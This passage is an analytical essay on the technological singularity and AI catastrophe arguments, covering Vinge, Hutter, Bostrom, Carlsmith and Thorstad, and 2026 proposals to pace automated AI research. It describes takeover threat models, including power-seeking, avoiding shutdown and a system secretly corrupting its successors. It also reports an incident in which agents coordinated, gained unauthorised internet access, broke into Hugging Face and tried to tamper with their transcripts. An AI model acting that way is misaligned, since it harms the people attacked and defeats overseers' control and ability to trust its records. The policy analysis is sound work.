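Another participant, Damien Sullivan, went further and argued that an open-minded person with enough time and data could understand anything a superhuman mind did, since a person can in principle carry out any computation. His argument has the same weakness as Yampolskiy's appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, because what a person can do in principle may be impossible in practice. A person reading one step a second would need almost 32,000 years to get through a proof with a trillion steps.

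Hal Finney, a participant in the mailing-list discussion, doubted that the comparison with animals supports Vinge at all. A butterfly follows a simple rule of avoiding large animals, so it correctly treats people as a possible danger. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people without understanding them. People might similarly be able to predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that mattered to them.

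But an insect's rules deal with dangers its ancestors faced. A butterfly that avoids large animals has no defence against an aeroplane spraying insecticide. Vinge worries that the events that matter most to people could be equally unlike anything they have experienced.

In his reply, Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He restated his claim as a prediction that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He had also come to find Hanson's view more plausible over the previous five or ten years. He could imagine a superhuman whose conscious mind was no deeper than a person's but which relied on extraordinarily good intuition, much as people rely on mental processes they are unaware of.

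Vinge still leaned towards the strong claim, but he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds and called such speculation "a matter of life and death" if the change was gradual.

In *Singularity* (1998), a message to the mailing list, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that the new wording was hard to object to. The weaker claim is credible but of little use to forecasters, because Vinge did not specify how much less understandable progress would become or how to distinguish this from the ordinary difficulty of forecasting.

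### Insiders and outsiders

Hutter compares what insiders and outsiders would observe during an explosion. Insiders are software minds running on the computers involved, and outsiders are ordinary people watching. In one case, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever faster computer. Outsiders could at first record what happened inside and replay it slowly. But if the society inside ran a thousand times as fast as theirs, anyone who watched all of it at normal speed would fall another 999 years behind each year. Eventually outsiders could no longer record events and could measure only coarse physical properties of the system, such as heat.

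Hutter adds an argument from information theory. A software society would have good reasons to compress its data, such as saving memory, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Outsiders might therefore be unable to tell an extremely intelligent society from random noise.

If the machines' communication sounded like noise to people, it would hide what the machines were thinking. People could still observe what the machines did, such as designing medicines or building power stations. In the same way, an encrypted phone call sounds like noise, but anyone watching the callers can see what they do next.

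Insiders whose whole world sped up with them would notice only that the outside world slowed down. If their speed grew hyperbolically, they could live through an endless future before a particular date on the outsiders' calendar. Hutter points out that a black hole has the opposite effect. An astronaut who falls into one reaches the centre in a finite time by her own watch, while a distant observer sees her slow down and never cross the edge.

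In Hutter's other case, the computers spread instead of getting faster. He expects them to outcompete people for matter and energy, so that people would probably have to flee and would eventually have nowhere to go. People could predict this without understanding any of the computers' thinking. But the prediction assumes that the computers would have no reason to leave people enough to live on, so it depends on the computers' goals as well as their abilities.

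### Horizons and singularities in physics

The terms "event horizon" and "singularity" refer to different parts of a black hole, its boundary and its centre. For a black hole that does not rotate, the radius of the horizon is

r = 2GM/c²

where M is the black hole's mass, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a horizon about 3 km from its centre. At the centre, Einstein's theory of gravity predicts infinite curvature of space and time.

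A person who fell through the horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special. The black hole in the middle of our galaxy has about four million times the mass of the Sun. At its horizon, the gravity at the person's head and feet would differ by only about a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity. If the black hole did not rotate, the person would reach the singularity within about a minute.

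The standard equations for a black hole also contain an infinity at the horizon, called a coordinate singularity, which physicists can remove by choosing better coordinates. Longitude has a similar problem at the North Pole, where all its lines meet although the ground there is ordinary. The singularity at the centre of the black hole is essential, because the curvature itself becomes infinite there and no change of coordinates can remove it.

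Infinities in models of AI can also come from the choice of scale, as with Hutter's chess program. If changing the scale doesn't remove the infinity, Ord suggests doing what physicists often do and taking it as a sign that the model must break down before that point, and that something it leaves out must take over.

Vinge told the symposium that he had meant something close to this by "singularity". He meant a place where a simple model fails and people need a more complicated description, not that anything would become infinite. On this reading, a singularity leaves open whether a better model exists and gives people a reason to look for one, as physicists do when they try to combine gravity with quantum theory.

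The event horizon of a black hole is a poor metaphor for a failure of prediction. When *FAI FAQ draft*, an introductory text posted online for comment, made the comparison, a reader pointed out that physics works at the horizon and breaks down only at or near the black hole's singularity. Another reader noted that Vinge's 1993 paper does not mention black holes or event horizons.

Michael Lorrey argued on the mailing list that the singularity would always lie ahead, like an ordinary horizon on Earth, which recedes as the viewer moves, because people who became more intelligent would also see further. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might see it this way. But he thought the change, which he compared to an embryo becoming a child, was too great to describe as the same individual moving towards a horizon.

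A black hole's horizon prevents people outside from seeing in and people inside from coming back. Elsewhere, these two problems can occur separately. A driver in thick fog can turn round despite not being able to see ahead. Someone who has jumped off a cliff can see the ground but cannot go back.

Handing control to machines could be irreversible even if everyone foresaw the result. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* warns that people will probably be unable to react once superintelligent AI has emerged, because they will no longer control events. It also argues that people can expect profound changes without knowing what they will be, so unpredictability is no excuse for delay.

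Hutter suggests that a singularity may already be unavoidable because market forces and technology are so hard to resist. He compares this to a spaceship close to a black hole that could escape in principle but has engines that are too weak. The crew could cross the horizon without noticing, and people might similarly recognise their own point of no return only after passing it.

### Forecasts of disaster and paradise

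If nothing past the singularity could be predicted, nobody could justifiably predict either disaster or paradise with confidence. Yet Vinge predicted in his 1993 paper that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived.

In his comment at the symposium, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not model the singularity but still expected it to be good, because superintelligences would be better at working out what is right. He later expected superintelligence to kill everyone. The two forecasts reflect different views of how intelligence affects goals, but the strong claim that nothing past the singularity can be predicted would rule out both.

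The claim that events past the singularity cannot be predicted does not imply that disaster and paradise are equally likely. Someone who divided the possible outcomes into good and bad might give each a 50% chance, while someone who listed extinction, subjection, peaceful coexistence and a golden age might give each 25%. People who know nothing about the outcome have no reason to prefer one list to the other.

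Bostrom raised the practical objection that if people cannot foresee how their actions will affect the world after the singularity, they have no reason to try to make it go well. Anyone who urges caution, or who urges developers to go faster for the sake of future benefits, therefore has to believe that at least some consequences are predictable.

Nielsen suggested a more useful standard, under which people can predict something if they have grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely.

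By this standard, Vinge's weaker claim is a reason to be less confident, whichever outcome one expects. Suppose one forecaster gives disaster a 90% chance and another gives it 5%. Both then decide there is an even chance that their reasoning does not apply to superhuman minds, and that if it doesn't, the chance of disaster is 40%. Their forecasts become 65% and 22.5%. They still disagree, and evidence about the goals AI systems acquire could change either forecast.

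## What the claim adds to arguments about catastrophe

Most forecasts of an AI catastrophe combine a claim about how quickly AI will improve with a claim about what goals AI systems will have. The singularity claim is only about speed. Some arguments for catastrophe depend on that claim, while others require only that AI systems be powerful and that people be unable to control them.

### Bostrom's route

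The best-known argument comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Its conclusion is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. As Thorstad reconstructs it, the argument has these premises:

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| AI becomes superintelligent within minutes to days of reaching human level, or at most within months or years | Speed |
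| One project therefore gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world | Speed |
| Its system has "cognitive superpowers" that let it become the only decision-maker at the global level | Power |
| A system can combine great intelligence with almost any goal | Goals |
| Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off | Goals |

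Speed matters because it turns a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. If a rival follows the same path as the leader three months behind, the leader is about 19% more capable when capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable when it doubles every month. The gap would be smaller if ideas spread between companies, as Hanson expected in his debate with Yudkowsky.

Once one system dominates, its goals determine what happens, because nobody can correct it. If the system were obedient, its dominance would instead give control of the world to whoever gave it orders.

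A fast rise in intelligence does not guarantee an equally fast rise in power. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) lists six conditions that together would produce a catastrophe within weeks, and only the last concerns what the system does with its power. The others include learning whatever it still needs to know and turning that knowledge into control over the world. In Luuk's simulation, a system that chose hypotheses perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as physical experiments are, and 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster. The simulation assumes that intelligence cannot shorten a test, which is debatable. Luuk also accepts that purely digital routes to catastrophe could be fast.

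### Thorstad's three burdens

Thorstad argues that doubting an intelligence explosion is an underrated way to resist Bostrom's conclusion. A slower rise gives competitors time to catch up and people time to react. He welcomes arguments for existential risk that don't assume an explosion, but says they face three burdens that Bostrom's argument avoids.

His main example is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith argues that people will have strong incentives to build AI systems that can plan and act in the world, that some of these systems may seek power in ways nobody intended, and that people may fail to stop them. The argument relies on abilities more ordinary than superpowers, such as hacking, earning money, coordinating, influencing people and gaining access to weapons.

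The first task is to explain how AI could come to dominate if no system is far ahead of the rest. Carlsmith's best reply is that many systems could hold power together if they had the same flaw and found it useful to cooperate.

An incident in July 2026 makes cooperation of this kind easier to imagine. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. According to GovAI, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an article by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the agents ran on two different models. But cooperating on a test is very different from governing a country, and systems with conflicting goals might well oppose one another.

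The second burden is to show that ordinary abilities are enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad, citing Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, points out that even using every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of one. He adds that Carlsmith offers little support for the claim that these abilities would let AI permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

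One reply is that a nuclear weapon does its damage once and survivors can rebuild, whereas an AI system could keep acting against them. Permanent disempowerment also doesn't require killing everyone. If AI systems already ran most of the economy and the armed forces, people might be unable to take control back. This makes the catastrophe easier to picture, but Thorstad is right that the claim still needs a detailed argument, especially about why people would hand over so much control before noticing a problem.

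The third burden is to show that the danger is urgent. If it is far off, Thorstad writes, safety research on today's systems may not apply to later ones, and future generations will be richer and better informed. This is his weakest objection to current arguments, because a gradual rise can start soon. If human-level AI arrived in 2028 and then improved at a steady pace, the risk would be urgent even without an intelligence explosion.

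Doubts about an explosion should therefore lower the estimated risk without removing it. Suppose someone gives an explosion a 40% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% with an explosion and 5% without one. Their total risk of catastrophe is then 15%. If Thorstad persuades them to lower the chance of an explosion to 5%, the total falls to about 6%, and most of that comes from cases without an explosion.

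### Ten times as fast, without an explosion

Ord does not find the obstacles to infinite growth reassuring. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. The curve of progress would keep the same shape, compressed into a tenth of the time.

A tenfold speed-up can make growth very fast, even if that growth is too slow for an explosion. A thousandfold gain that would have taken twenty years would take two. Ord does not argue that a tenfold speed-up will happen, and it is well above METR's estimate of about twofold for Anthropic.

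The danger is greatest where safeguards depend on calendar time. If AI progress were ten times faster, AI would advance by twenty years' worth during the two years it might take to pass a law. A company that released a new model every six months would put five years' worth of progress into each one. Ord worries that society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones arrived. More frequent releases would make the steps smaller, but people would still need time to notice what went wrong.

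AI could speed up some safeguards too. GovAI expects attack and defence to keep pace with each other more easily in cybersecurity, where both are mostly digital, although organisations may still be slow to install fixes. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

Delays can also protect people. In one version of Luuk's simulation, some steps require slow outside authorisation. In the digital case, this cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. An approval process has this effect only if the agent cannot get around it, and OpenAI's agents did get around the restrictions on their internet access.

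### The September 2026 warning

GovAI's paper on automated AI research is the most prominent recent attempt to persuade governments to prepare for an explosion. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth are also authors, so the paper is not independent support for their earlier work on the returns ratio.

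The paper argues that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, but gives no probability. According to Anthropic figures it cites, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the returns ratio stayed at recent estimates and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

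The paper describes three dangers:

- AI capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt.
- People could lose control of AI systems, for instance if a system with harmful goals secretly corrupted its successors.
- A state or company could turn a modest lead into a decisive one and escape the usual checks on its power.

The last danger is that a group of people could use AI to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. This requires AI capabilities to rise quickly, but it doesn't require a flaw in the AI's goals. Even the prospect of such a lead could tempt a rival to attack first.

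Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors want governments to require companies to report how far they have automated research and how fast their AI is improving. Governments could also place auditors inside the companies, as the United States does with inspectors at nuclear power plants. To control an explosion, the paper recommends measures such as isolated computer networks, options to shut down particular experiments, and a speed limit on capabilities growth. It also calls for emergency plans and better medical defences, because these can take years to prepare.

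The paper acknowledges most of the technical objections, including the shortage of computing power and the time training takes. Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the paper treats an explosion as far from certain. The paper also warns that a government could abuse the power to slow research by restricting every company except a favoured one.

Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI could automate only short stretches of research and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's later findings at Anthropic count against the second claim, but they do not show that AI can run long research projects by itself.

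The economist Noah Smith raises a different objection on his blog, Noahpinion. He argues that an explosion is not obviously more dangerous than the current rate of progress, which he expects to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. If he is right, it would be a mistake to wait for signs of an explosion before preparing, but there is also less reason to make an explosion the focus of policy.

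### Whether competition makes it unavoidable

Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote in 1993. Even if every government feared it, the economic and military advantages of better automation would be so great that a ban would only ensure someone else got there first.

Many people at AI companies accept the premise about competition but reject the conclusion. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down until safety research can catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined him the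 same day.

So far, the companies' behaviour gives both sides some support. Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next Astra model after the Hugging Face incident, so a company can stop, at least briefly, even in a race. But 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI released Astra after outside testers said they could not tell whether it was safe. OpenAI's rules also allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

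In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic adds to this pressure by racing to superintelligence itself. An agreement between companies could help, but Holland & Knight warns that American competition law may treat it as an illegal agreement to restrict output, so companies would probably need the government's help.

Vinge's argument is harder to answer when applied to rival countries. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that American restrictions would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The restrictions would slow China only while its companies depended on American progress. If they lasted long enough, China could catch up and continue alone.

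A country's incentive to race also depends on what it expects to win. Governments would see no advantage in coming first if they believed that the first superintelligence would escape everyone's control. But if they expected it to obey its builder, coming first could bring a decisive strategic advantage, and an agreement would be much harder to keep. The government least worried about losing control could then set the pace for everyone, unless the others could verify what it was doing and put pressure on it.

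Smith thinks AI progress could be slowed but not completely halted, and that slowing it would achieve little. Halving the pace might postpone an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. But several more years could still be valuable for safeguards that take that long to build.

Ord's calculation also covers only the approach to the explosion, but a speed limit could continue to apply afterwards. A limit of 10% a month would hold growth in capability to about threefold a year, however strong the feedback loop became. Enforcing it would require an agreed measure of capability and a way to detect secret research. He also mentions compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability and bans on some kinds of self-improvement, which would require similar checks.

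Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports developing such mechanisms but complains that nobody has yet worked out what "pacing" would mean in practice. He expects governments to attempt it anyway once the speed of progress frightens them, and fears they will choose a bad design if nobody has prepared a better one.
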